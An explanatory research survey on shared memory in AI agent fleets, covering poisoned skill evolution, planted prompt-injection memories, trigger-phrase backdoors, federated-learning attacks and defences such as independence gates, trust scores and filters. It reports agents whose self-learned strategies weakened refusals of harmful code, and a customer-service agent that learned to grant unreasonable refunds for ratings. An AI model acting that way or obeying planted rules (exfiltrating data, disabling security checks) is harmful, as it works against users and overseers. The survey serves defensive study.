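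The more a retrieved record's task resembled the current one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this *experience-following*. It helps when the stored output is right, but when it is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error, and storing the new attempt gives later tasks another bad example. To isolate this *error propagation*, the researchers gave the driving agent the same retrieved records with the outputs corrected. An agent that stored every attempt did worse from the start than the version given corrected outputs, and the gap grew as it worked.

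The table shows how often each agent succeeded under different rules for what to store.

| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its starting records | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
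| The same, minus records that had proved unhelpful | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that stored nothing new. For the last row, the software deleted a record if agents had retrieved it several times and had done poorly with it on average. A stricter version also deleted records that agents rarely retrieved. With that version, the health agent had 248 records and succeeded 42.9 percent of the time, compared with 13.0 percent with 2,411 unselected records.

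The row with a language model as judge is the closest to a live fleet. When that judge also decided which records to delete as unhelpful, the network agent's success fell from 60.7 to 53.1 percent, because the judge threw out good records too. A current model would probably judge better.

Xiong and colleagues also reordered the tasks so that the main type of task changed twice, and performance held up fairly well. This tests whether an agent can cope with new kinds of work, but not whether it can cope with stale facts, because the old records were still correct.

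### Faulty lessons from correct experience

Models can also draw wrong lessons from accurate records. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles that it could solve without memory. A model with access to the correct solutions updated a set of written lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 solved only about 53 percent of the same puzzles. When the model instead distilled all the solutions in one pass, GPT-5.4 still solved all of them.

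Each rewrite of a lesson can remove the conditions under which it holds. In ALFWorld, lessons misled the agent when it applied them across related chores, such as moving an object and cleaning an object before moving it. In a simulated web shop, one stored entry led the agent to keep clicking to the next page instead of buying, and its success rate rose when the researchers deleted that entry.

Zhang and colleagues then compared ways of updating the store. Accuracy was 43.2 percent when the model rewrote lessons in place, 70.0 percent when it could only add new lessons without seeing the old ones, and 76.6 percent when the agent kept raw trajectories and no lessons. More capable models also declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent without memory. When it controlled its own memory, it peaked at 80 percent and then fell to 68. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58 percent and then fell to 48, still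 a net gain.

These were single agents, but SkillClaw also revises its shared skills repeatedly. Its nightly trial should catch some of the damage. Keeping the original sessions would let an evolver rebuild a deteriorated skill from them.

### Experience that weakens caution

Shao and colleagues use *misevolution* to mean that an agent's learning from its own work leads to harmful behaviour nobody intended. They had a coding agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, distil strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repair. In a standard test, the agent refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4 percent with the strategies in its context. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose less, from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. The model's weights had not changed, so the difference came from the strategies.

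In another test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 histories of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each followed by a new request. Seven leading models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8 percent of cases on average, and never did so without the histories. Because the researchers designed the histories to contain a tempting pattern, the test shows how readily agents follow such a pattern but not how often one arises.

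An agent can learn a wrong lesson suddenly. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the agent behaved steadily until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings, and its rate of unsafe answers jumped.

Shao and colleagues found that it helped to tell the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide independently. Refusals of harmful coding requests rose from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, working harmful code fell from 20.6 to 13.1 percent, and bad decisions in the 40 cases fell from 71.8 to 51.4 percent. None of these figures returned to its original level.

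In all these experiments, each agent had its own memory. In a fleet, the lesson from one refund could reach every customer service instance, but the experiments didn't test this. A follow-up by Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Practice Makes Unsafe*, covers 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, including SkillClaw, and again each agent had its own library. All 21 combinations produced unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in later, harmless tasks. However, nine of the 21 tasks in each run were malicious, so this is closer to planting lessons than to honest error.

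### Several agents on one store

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of a shared store. In each run, six agents worked for six rounds with one store and a set of invented sources, some of them false. Another agent then answered a question using only the store.

When the store held one false claim and nothing to contradict it, the answering agent repeated the claim in 97 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model. The most capable model, Claude Opus 5, repeated it about as often as the small ones. When the store also held a contradicting true claim, the agent gave only the false answer in 15 percent of cases and both answers in another 29 percent. A contradiction in the store can therefore be useful, and an evolver that removes it may remove the only warning. The protection weakened as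 false claims accumulated, and with three or more against one true claim, the agent gave only the false answer in 42 percent of cases.

The answering agent could not check claims. Instances in a fleet often can, but the agents that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested often skipped such checks.

*Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) reports a smaller test in which one agent read another's records, which came from a judge that favoured long answers. The reading agent picked up the preference when it ran on an older DeepSeek model, but not on a newer one or, in a single run, on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some kinds of contamination may therefore become less of a problem as models improve.

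### A hundred confirmations from one observation

Suppose that 100 instances read the note about clearing the cache, follow it and connect to the invoice service. Their trajectories show the step followed by success, so an evolver that counts cases finds 101 in favour of the lesson and none against. But the service was running, so the instances would have connected anyway, and their success is no evidence that the step helps.

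The evolver can become far too confident. Suppose it starts with even odds, and an independent report of success is twice as likely if the lesson is right as if it is wrong. The first report raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67 percent. If the evolver treats the other 100 reports as independent too, it will calculate odds of 2¹⁰¹ (about 2.5 × 10³⁰) to 1, when the correct odds are still 2 to 1. Under MemCo's voting rule, the lesson's score would rise from 0.27, too low for admission, to 0.97. Ten instances that connected without clearing the cache would be more informative than all 100 confirmations.

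Distilling can hide the problem. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows an ALFWorld memory about a desk lamp. As different tasks confirmed the memory, the details of those tasks disappeared from its text. The confirmations were sound, but someone who had only the final text couldn't have known that.

Li and colleagues measured part of this loop. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 made an average of 8.3 claims per run when they could read the store and 2.2 when they couldn't, so about three quarters of their claims depended on reading it. The number of false claims that entered the store was nearly the same, 28 with reading and 27 without. But the store admitted every claim, so repetition could not help a false one get in. Nobody has yet tested whether repetition would help under a rule that counts votes.

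Economists have studied the same problem in people. In an *information cascade*, it makes sense for people to ignore their own evidence and follow those who chose before them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a model in which people decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each person has a private clue that is right with probability p, and sees the earlier choices but not the clues behind them.

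Ann follows her clue. Bob follows his if it agrees with Ann's choice and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If both adopt, Carol should adopt whatever her own clue suggests, since Ann's clue was favourable and Bob's probably was. Carol's choice therefore reveals nothing about her clue, and everyone after her is in the same position. If Ann and Bob choose differently, their clues cancel out and Carol starts afresh. The first two people both choose wrongly with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2 and both choose rightly with probability p(1 + p)/2, so the chance that the group ends up in a wrong cascade is

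(1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

If each clue is right 70 percent of the time, the group settles on the wrong choice about 25 percent of the time, however many people follow. If 100 people could see one another's clues, most of the clues would point to the wrong choice less than once in 10,000 times. Later instances are in Carol's position when a note gives only its conclusion, but they can see the clue if the note links to the original trajectory.

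Unlike the people in this model, instances also see results. A wrong port makes the next connection fail, which should end the cascade. A needless step or an overgenerous refund can persist much longer because it causes no visible failure.

Language models follow one another's choices. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues had agents running on 13 models recommend songs from their titles and lyrics. Some agents could see how many recommendations each song already had. In 12 of the 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts did. When the songs were also listed in order of popularity, this was true of all 13. More capable models were generally less susceptible to herding. Taste in songs has no right answer, so the experiment is only a rough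 guide to stores such as the one in *Selm* (2026), where votes raise or lower the confidence assigned to a skill.

An admission rule can be designed to count only independent evidence. In Li and colleagues' experiment, rules that merged near-identical sources and required two separate ones kept out 69 to 88 percent of false claims, but also 87 to 95 percent of true ones. The rules still let most reworded copies through.

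In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) had people review 133 potentially important lessons drawn from the records of coding agents. By their strict standard, none was safe to add to memory automatically. Eleven had passed an automatic verification check, but these were things like routine output from test software and copied file contents.

One alternative is human review, which takes a lot of work. Among 120 candidate lessons from Qi and colleagues' own projects, a rule that checked only source and scope admitted 105, and 37 percent of those should have been rejected. When people reviewed every lesson that lacked independent support, that share fell to 3 percent, but they had to review 49 percent of the candidates.

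## Experiments: deliberately poisoned contributions

If the evolver learns from every user's sessions, a hostile user can misdirect the fleet without access to its shared store. They can work like any other customer, leave a few misleading records and wait for the evolver to turn them into guidance. In the invoice example, a dishonest employee could leave several sessions that seem to show that requests succeed only through a particular server. That server copies every invoice to an outsider. If the evolver adopts this as a rule, the instances that work for honest colleagues will send their invoices through that server too.

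The company's own evolver would write this rule, so checking who produced the skill would not reveal a problem. The attack works because the evolver turns untrusted text from experience into instructions that every instance follows.

### Three hostile records in thirty

*When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this attack on two systems, SkillClaw and Trace2Skill. SkillClaw rewrites skills from many users' sessions, and Trace2Skill merges edits from separately analysed trajectories. The attacker could read the current skill and contribute sessions, but couldn't edit the skill or see other users' sessions or the evolver's instructions.

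Such an attack succeeds only if the hostile records get through any filter, the evolver credits the harmful step with the outcome of the task, and the step survives the rewriting that produces the final text. Chen and colleagues regard the second condition as the main obstacle. When their records gave the evolver little reason to credit the step, the attack succeeded in only 8 or 11 of 25 trials, compared with 25 of 25 for the full version.

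The main experiment used a skill for working with spreadsheets. In each trial, the evolver received 27 honest records and 3 hostile ones and ran one round of evolution. The team tested four harmful rules on six evolver models, with 25 trials for each combination. The rules named harmless stand-ins, and no agent carried them out. An attack counted as successful if the resulting skill contained newly written text stating the harmful rule.

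On SkillClaw, the evolver wrote the rule into the skill in 546 of 600 trials, or 91 percent. GPT-5.4 was the most resistant evolver but still did so in 70 of 100 trials. DeepSeek-V3.2 and the larger of two Qwen models each did so in all 100. In a separate test, four evolvers had to create a skill from scratch, and they included the rule 490 times out of 600.

Trace2Skill adopted the rule less often, in 369 of 600 trials, or 61.5 percent. The table shows how much this depended on the rule.

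| What the harmful rule told agents to do | SkillClaw, of 150 trials | Trace2Skill, of 150 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Send confidential data to an outsider | 137 | 101 |
| Delete the source files after finishing | 139 | 124 |
| Fetch software from the attacker's source | 124 | 116 |
| Switch off security checks | 146 | 28 |

The rule about switching off security checks spread most easily on SkillClaw and least easily on Trace2Skill. In these trials, Trace2Skill learned from failed tasks, so its evolver looked for steps the agent had missed, and switching off a security check seldom looks like the missing step in a spreadsheet task. SkillClaw summarises whole sessions, so the rule could pass for ordinary advice about the workflow. Because the evolver's design affects which harmful rules spread most easily, a company can't guard only against the rules that ranked worst on one system.

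### Why repetition works

Chen and colleagues then used a single evolver and varied the number of hostile records and the size of the batch.

| Hostile records | All records in the batch | Trials in which the skill adopted the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 of 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 22 of 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 of 5 |

The big jump is from one poisoned record to two. An evolver has to separate accidents from patterns, and recurrence is its main evidence. An odd step in one session may come from a user's mistake or an unusual machine, but the same step in two sessions on different tasks looks worth teaching. Trace2Skill's merging instructions and MemCo's voting rule both reward recurrence. An evolver therefore can't protect itself by ignoring repeated evidence, because it needs that evidence to find patterns.

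The number of hostile records mattered more than their share of the batch. Three records in 100 were almost as effective as three in 30, and the difference is small enough to be chance. If this holds for larger batches, a fleet doesn't become much safer as it grows, because an attacker needs about the same few records while more instances read the result. Nobody has tested batches of thousands, though. Skills for rare work are probably the most exposed, because few sessions use them and the nightly trial may miss their tasks.

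### What the trials left out

SkillClaw has two optional quality controls, a judge of session quality and a check before release. Chen and colleagues switched both off for the main experiment, so the 91 percent figure applies to SkillClaw without them.

Those controls would probably have stopped some of the attacks, but they check for poor work, not bad intentions. A skill that tells agents to delete source files might fail a trial if the judge notices that the files are gone, but one that produces a correct spreadsheet and also sends a password to a stranger can get full marks. If a trial measures only task success, such an edit can easily pass by luck, just as a useless one can. If the evolver also improves the skill when it adds the harmful rule, the edit is more likely to pass, and stricter statistics won't help. In one check on 100 ordinary spreadsheet tasks, an agent with a poisoned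 skill completed 20 percent and an agent with no skill completed 18 percent. The difference is too small to prove a benefit, but it gives no sign that poisoning ruins a skill for its normal purpose.

The experiment also ended once the skill was written, so it doesn't show how many agents would have loaded the skill, reached the harmful rule and obeyed it. Some models would refuse to send a password to an unknown address even if a skill contained that instruction, and some companies' software would block the connection.

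Stopping after one round may, on the other hand, understate the danger. Once the rule is in the skill, honest users' instances follow it, and their sessions record successes after the rule was used. At the next round, the evolver would find dozens of records supporting the rule, nearly all from honest users. This is the problem of a hundred confirmations from one observation, but here an attacker chose the observation. Chen and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't measure it.

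### Poisoning with genuine successes

*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), published two months after the study of SkillClaw, showed that poisoned records don't have to contain anything false. Every record in the attack describes a task that an agent completed correctly, using a method that was right for that task. The attack deliberately induces negative transfer, which happens when the evolver drops the conditions under which the method works and recommends it everywhere.

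One example concerns renumbering the rows of a data table after selecting some of them. This is correct when the task calls for fresh row numbers, but the finished skill included advice to do it after any selection. An agent that followed the skill failed a problem it had solved without it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on Trace2Skill and on AutoSkill, a system that builds skills from a user's dialogues. They counted the tasks that an agent had solved before the attack and then got wrong in the way the planted rule would predict. The highest rate was 95.71 percent, with skills from Trace2Skill on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The agent's accuracy on that test fell from 78.6 to 3.8 percent. In the other five combinations of system and test, the rate was between 17.9 and 73.7 percent.

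The headline figure of 95.71 percent also depends on the model. It comes from DeepSeek V4-Flash, and the same system and test gave 17.2 percent with GPT-5.5. Repetition again raised the rate, from 23.5 percent with five records to 73.5 percent with ten and 95.71 percent with fifteen.

The attacker in these tests had much more power than an ordinary contributor to a shared pool. The attacker chose all 15 records used to create the skill, so the evolver saw no honest records that might have shown where the method fails. The attacker could also attach explanations of why each task had succeeded. Without those explanations, accuracy on one language test with AutoSkill recovered from 24 to 96 percent, but accuracy on a programming test hardly changed. As a simple precaution, an operator could therefore keep contributors' explanations away from the evolver. It is unknown how well the attack would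 work with 3 such records among 27 honest ones.

### Why the two studies disagree

*SkillPoison* also includes a small trial of the earlier attack, with nine attempts on Trace2Skill and nine on AutoSkill. None got a whole harmful rule into a skill, and Trace2Skill rejected all nine as unsafe. Chen and colleagues had succeeded on Trace2Skill 61.5 percent of the time. At that rate, nine attempts would all fail less than once in 5,000 times, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

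The choice of rule might explain the difference. The rule about switching off security checks got into Trace2Skill's skills in only 18.7 percent of trials, and at that rate nine straight failures would happen about 16 percent of the time. If the later trial used rules that looked equally suspicious, the two results are compatible. The models also differed, which can change the result considerably. In the table of evolvers on SkillClaw, GPT-5.4 adopted the rule about the attacker's software source in 7 of 25 trials, while three other models adopted it in all 25. The standard of success differed too. Zhang and colleagues counted only the complete behaviour as a success and recorded partial versions separately.

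Their own main experiment supports the first explanation. They gave every attack the same innocent-looking rule to plant and 15 records to plant it with. The earlier attack reached 93.55 percent in the setting where SkillPoison reached 95.71. It was much weaker in other settings, with 10.7 percent on the programming test, but it doesn't fail in general. Most likely, evolvers often recognise a planted rule when it looks harmful but rarely when it looks like good practice. Zhang and colleagues didn't test SkillClaw, so the 91 percent result on that system remains unchallenged.

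### Planted entries in an agent's memory

An attacker may not need an account, because agents read web pages, emails and documents, and many save what seems useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases in which an outsider plants an instruction in material that an agent reads during an ordinary task. It measures whether the agent saves the planted instruction and whether a saved instruction affects a later session.

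The two assistants tested ran on the same model. OpenClaw, the program whose users SkillClaw serves, saved the planted instruction in 34 percent of cases, and 17 percent of the saved instructions affected a later session. Hermes saved 67 percent, and 65 percent of those had an effect. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and then averaging gives an overall success rate of about 5 percent for OpenClaw and 43 percent for Hermes. OpenClaw's agent has to search for an entry in its memory, whereas Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory into every session, which helps it remember but also makes it easier to poison.

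MPBench excludes stores that several users share, but its figures can be used to estimate the effect of sharing. Suppose ten instances share one unchecked store, so that each can read whatever the others save, and all ten read the same planted page. If each saved the instruction independently 34 percent of the time, the chance that at least one saved it would be about 98 percent. Copies of one model tend to react alike, so the true figure would be lower, though never below 34 percent.

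In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed a single planted observation for much longer. Their benchmark has 155 series of tasks, some up to 60 sessions long, and supports five memory systems. In the simplest series, where an agent kept to one kind of work, four of the systems stored the planted text at least 97 percent of the time. The fifth, Mem0, which extracts facts from each session instead of keeping it whole, stored the text 61 percent of the time. In 15 to 46 percent of the series, depending on the memory system, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session. When the researchers adapted the text to each memory system, this rose to between 30 and 71 percent.

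The agent also copied the planted text into entries that it wrote or rewrote later. With the adapted version, 37 to 63 percent of the sessions that retrieved the text got it at least partly from these copies. Deleting the original entry would have left them in place.

A memory that already held a long history of ordinary conversations gave some protection, because genuine entries competed with the planted one. With such a memory, the agent followed the attacker in at most 5.3 percent of later tasks, and never with the Letta system. Even so, with the worst system, 45 percent of the series had at least one affected session. *MemoryDojo* doesn't test defences, and each memory in it belongs to only one agent.

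### The shared workplace channel

Office chat is the setting closest to a fleet. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant in a team's channel that picks out facts from the conversation and uses them to answer everyone. Any member, or anyone who has taken over a member's account, can write in the channel, so any message could add to the memory the whole team shares. The paper names Anthropic's Claude Tag, a team agent for Slack, as an example of this design.

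The channel is the researchers' scenario; their main experiments used three separate agents, for personal, medical and financial questions. Each memory held 2,000 honest entries and one planted entry, which was meant to take effect only when a particular phrase appeared. With three memory systems that select and rewrite what they store, the agent gave the attacker's answer to 77 to 95 percent of the questions that contained the phrase. Its accuracy on other questions stayed about the same, so users would not notice the attack, and a nightly trial on ordinary tasks would not reveal it.

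Distilling made cruder attacks less effective. An older method fooled the personal agent 72 percent of the time when the memory kept text word for word, but only 2 to 31 percent of the time when the memory selected and rewrote it. Wang and colleagues designed their attack to survive distilling, and it did.

### Requiring independent support

An evolver that adopts whatever recurs could check where the repetitions come from. Chen and colleagues tried a gate that admits a new rule only if its support comes from at least three users and three distinct groups of records. The gate also rejects a rule if one group supplies most of the evidence, and lowers a rule's score if the records are worded too similarly. In a small pilot, it blocked all 25 attacks that came from a single group and admitted one legitimate rule with varied support.

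Blocking 25 of 25 is good evidence that the gate works against that particular attack, since its true failure rate is unlikely to be above 11 percent. Testing one honest rule gives almost no evidence about how often the gate rejects good rules, since a gate that wrongly rejected half of them would pass such a test half the time. In the earlier experiment on shared memory, the two-source rules also kept out most of the true claims, which suggests that a gate can block a lot of good material.

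The delay, at least, is easy to estimate. In the fleet of 1,000 that meets a rare failure twice a day, waiting for three reports instead of one raises the number of failures from about three to about five. If the same fleet has 20 departments that each need their own remedy, the number of failures rises from 22 to about 62, and each department's wait for its lesson grows from ten days to about a month. Requiring three reports therefore adds few failures when everyone shares the problem, but many when the knowledge is local, which is where a pool has most to offer.

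*Sybil identities* are several accounts that one party runs to look like independent contributors. To pass this gate, an attacker needs three of them, each with a differently worded record, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated accounts may imitate diversity. The remaining protection depends on how hard it is to get accounts. Within a company, where each account belongs to an employee, the attacker needs accomplices or stolen passwords. On a public service with free registration, the attacker can create three accounts in a few minutes.

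An attacker can also get the support from honest people. If three employees' agents read the same planted web page and all save its advice, the gate counts three real users with no connection to one another. It would have to trace their records back to the page to detect that they share one source.

### Scoring contributors

A store can also judge contributors by their past behaviour. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes a memory system for several agents that gives each one a trust score of

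α / (α + β),

where α grows with evidence of good behaviour and β with evidence of bad behaviour, such as entries that contradict established facts. In the tests, every agent began with α = 2 and β = 1, for a score of 0.67, and the system blocks an agent from writing once its score falls below 0.3.

After 200 simulated operations each, honest agents had an average score of 0.946 and a malicious agent scored 0.048. A third kind of agent behaved well for 100 operations and then began to contradict what the store contained. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, low enough to block it. No honest agent lost write access.

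These tests involve long campaigns of obvious misbehaviour, but the attack on SkillClaw needed only three records. If each harmful record adds a full point to β, a new account that contributes three still scores 2/6, or 0.33, and can go on writing. An account with 100 good marks would still score 0.96 after three bad ones. An attacker who loses an account can open another, which starts at 0.67. Starting newcomers below the threshold would prevent this, but then honest new users couldn't contribute until they had earned trust some other way.

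The score also depends on the system detecting the bad behaviour. A contributor whose records all describe real successes, as in *SkillPoison*, never contradicts anything and receives only good marks.

### Filtering what goes in

Dash and colleagues tested four filters built to detect *prompt injection*, text written into a document or web page to give an agent orders. The best filter, PromptArmor, uses a large language model as a reviewer. It caught 68 percent of the attacks in MPBench and wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless texts. The others caught between 23 and 52 percent of the attacks, and two of them also flagged about half of the harmless texts. Retraining the filters on memory attacks or adapting them to such attacks improved two of them somewhat and made PromptArmor slightly worse.

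PromptArmor caught 84 percent of the attacks that contained explicit commands, but only 42.5 percent of those that read like ordinary facts or records of past work. At the lower rate, an attacker who needs two records to get through will succeed 61 percent of the time by sending three and 89 percent of the time by sending five. This assumes the filter's results for different records are independent. If similar records tend to get the same result, extra attempts help less, but a version that passes once will probably pass again.

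A filter that examines one record at a time can also miss harm that comes from several records together. Another paper called *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,227 cases and ran them on ten models. Without defences, planted memories changed the answer as intended in 55 to 67 percent of cases, depending on the model. Checks made when a record was written did well against single records that were plainly harmful, but much worse when the harm was spread over several individually harmless records or appeared only in a particular situation.

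This is a reason to check an entry again when an agent retrieves it, since the situation and the accompanying entries are known by then. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, combine a stricter policy on what to save with screening at retrieval. They report that this makes an attack that had entered personal assistants' memories about 98 percent of the time much less effective, with little loss of usefulness. But every check at retrieval takes time, and a fleet pools its experience partly so that its instances can skip such checks.

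Limits on an agent's actions still work when all of these defences fail. If a company's software lets agents connect only to approved servers, a skill that tells them to send invoices elsewhere has no effect, however many users seem to support it. These limits can't stop a rule that misuses a permitted action, for example by renumbering the rows of a table where the old numbers mattered.

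## Theorems and tests from federated learning

None of the defences against poisoned lessons comes with a proof of how many hostile contributors it can withstand. *Federated learning*, in which many devices train one model without handing over their data, has had such proofs since 2017. According to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), Google uses federated learning to predict the next word on its phone keyboard, Gboard, and Apple uses it for speech recognition in Siri.

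Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks some of the devices and sends them the current model. Each device trains the model on its own data and sends back an *update*, which is its new weights minus the weights it received. The server averages the updates, usually weighting each by the amount of data behind it, then adds the result to the model and starts the next round. This method is called *federated averaging*. The model is the shared store, and each update is a contribution to it.

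### One bad number among five

Suppose five devices send updates for a single weight: 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 100. The first four are honest, and their mean is 1.075. The fifth is from a *Byzantine contributor*, a participant that may send anything, through fault or malice. Including it raises the mean to 20.86.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one such contributor can defeat any weighted average. If it knows what the others sent, it can choose the result. To make the mean of these five updates −5, it sends −29.3, because the other four add up to 4.3 and the total must be −25. Adding honest devices doesn't help, since the attacker can send a larger number.

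The median of the five updates is 1.1, and it would still be 1.1 if the attacker sent a million. A *trimmed mean* drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 1.13 here. Updates to real models contain millions of numbers, and *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applies both rules to each number separately.

Blanchard and colleagues proposed a different rule, *Krum*, which picks one whole update and discards the others. If there are n updates and up to f of them may be bad, an update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. Krum picks the update with the lowest score. With five updates and one possible attacker, each score uses the two nearest neighbours.

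| Update | Nearest neighbours | Squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 1.3 and 1.1 | 9,741.69 + 9,781.21 | 19,522.90 |

Krum picks 1.0. When it scores an update, it ignores the updates farthest away, because two attackers could otherwise work together. Suppose a second attacker joins as a sixth device and sends 20.86, the mean of the other five updates. That number is also the mean of all six, so it has the smallest total squared distance to the group, and a rule that counted every distance would choose it.

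### How many bad contributors each rule withstands

Krum compares updates by their overall distance from one another, so it can miss a large change to a single weight. Suppose a model has a million weights and honest updates typically differ from one another by 0.01 in each. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 100. An attacker sends something close to the honest average, but with one weight changed by 5, which is 500 times the normal difference. The honest average is at a squared distance of about 50 from each honest update, and the changed weight adds 25, for a total of about 75. The attacker's update is therefore closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, so Krum picks it.

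*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) describes this kind of weakness and proposes a rule called *Bulyan* to limit it. Bulyan first uses a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select a set of plausible updates. Then, for each weight, it averages only the values closest to the median of that set, which removes the one extreme value. However, Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 contributors to withstand f bad ones. Withstanding even one attacker takes seven devices, so the five in the example are too few.

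| Rule | What the server uses | Bad contributors it can withstand among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | The mean of all updates | 0 |
| Median | The middle value for each weight | 49 |
| Trimmed mean | The mean for each weight after dropping the extremes | As many as it drops at each end, at most 49 |
| Krum | The single update with the closest neighbours | 48 |
| Bulyan | A trimmed mean of updates selected by Krum | 24 |

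Krum "withstands" attackers in the sense that the update it chooses is proven to point, on average, in roughly the same direction as the correct one, though attackers can still affect it. The proof assumes that honest updates all come from one distribution and lie close to the correct update. With 100 contributors, 20 of them bad, the typical honest update must miss the correct one by less than 1/36 of the correct update's length. A server can reduce this error by having each device average over more data.

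Yin and colleagues worked out the best that any rule could do. Suppose m devices each hold n data points and a share α of the devices is bad. For a standard class of well-behaved problems, no method can bring the error in the learned model below the order of

(1/√n) (α + 1/√m).

With 10,000 devices, the expression in brackets is 0.01 if all are honest and 0.11 if 10 percent are bad. Adding devices shrinks only the 1/√m term, so it can't reduce the error from a fixed share of bad contributors, although more data on each device can. The trimmed mean reaches this limit, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. The median does too if each device has enough data.

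These formulas leave out the size of the model. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that, under weaker assumptions about the data, the error of both rules can grow with the square root of the number of weights, which is a factor of 1,000 for a million weights. The paper proposes other rules that avoid this growth.

### Attacks that look normal

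The early defences assumed that an attacker would have to send updates far from the honest ones. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an attacker could do damage with small shifts in many weights, all within the normal spread of honest updates. When 20 percent of the contributors made such shifts together, an image classifier lost half its accuracy. The attack got past the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, and the attacker didn't need to see anyone else's data.

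An attacker may also use a *backdoor*, which makes a model misbehave only on inputs the attacker has chosen and leaves its accuracy on other inputs intact. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of cars that learn together to recognise road signs. A backdoor could make every car read a certain advertisement as a stop sign while still reading real signs correctly.

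In an experiment on next-word prediction, 8 malicious participants among 80,000 were enough to make the model suggest the attacker's word in half of the targeted sentences. The model's ordinary predictions remained as good as before. The same result took 400 participants when they could only feed false text into unmodified training software. Fewer are needed when participants control their own software, because they can then send any weights they choose.

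Krum made the attack stronger because it keeps only one update, so an attacker whose update it picks decides the whole round. Many federated systems can't use Krum or a median because they protect privacy with *secure aggregation*, a form of encryption that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not any single one. The server then can't compare updates or trace a bad one to its sender.

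The planted memories that took effect only when a particular phrase appeared were the written counterpart of a backdoor.

### How many phones an attacker would need

Shejwalkar and colleagues objected that much of this research assumed unrealistically powerful attackers. Attacks in the literature often involved up to 25 percent of participants. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attack on that scale would require 250 million phones. They consider 0.1 percent realistic for attackers who only falsify their data and 0.01 percent for those who alter the updates themselves. On Gboard, that would still mean a million phones for the first kind of attacker and 100,000 for the second.

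The table shows how accurate three models were when the server used a plain average.

| Task | No attack | False data from 0.1% of devices | Altered updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call this highly robust. That is fair for false data, but altered updates from one device in 10,000 lowered the accuracy of two of the models by 9 or 10 points. Their case for simple defences is stronger. With existing robust rules, even 1 percent of bad devices reduced accuracy by less than a point in most settings, and *norm bounding* protected about as well as more elaborate rules. Norm bounding shortens any update longer than a set limit to that limit. In the five-device example, a limit of 2 turns the 100 into a 2, and the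 mean becomes 1.26. The server can also cap how much data each device contributes.

The paper also considers groups of up to about a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals. False data had no effect in these groups, even with plain averaging. Altered updates seemed unlikely because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software.

All of these tests concern attacks that try to make the model worse in general, so they don't cover the backdoor that Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted with 8 of 80,000 participants. That is 0.01 percent, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for such an attack. Planting the backdoor with false text alone takes 400 participants, or 0.5 percent, which is five times the 0.1 percent they consider realistic for attacks of that kind.

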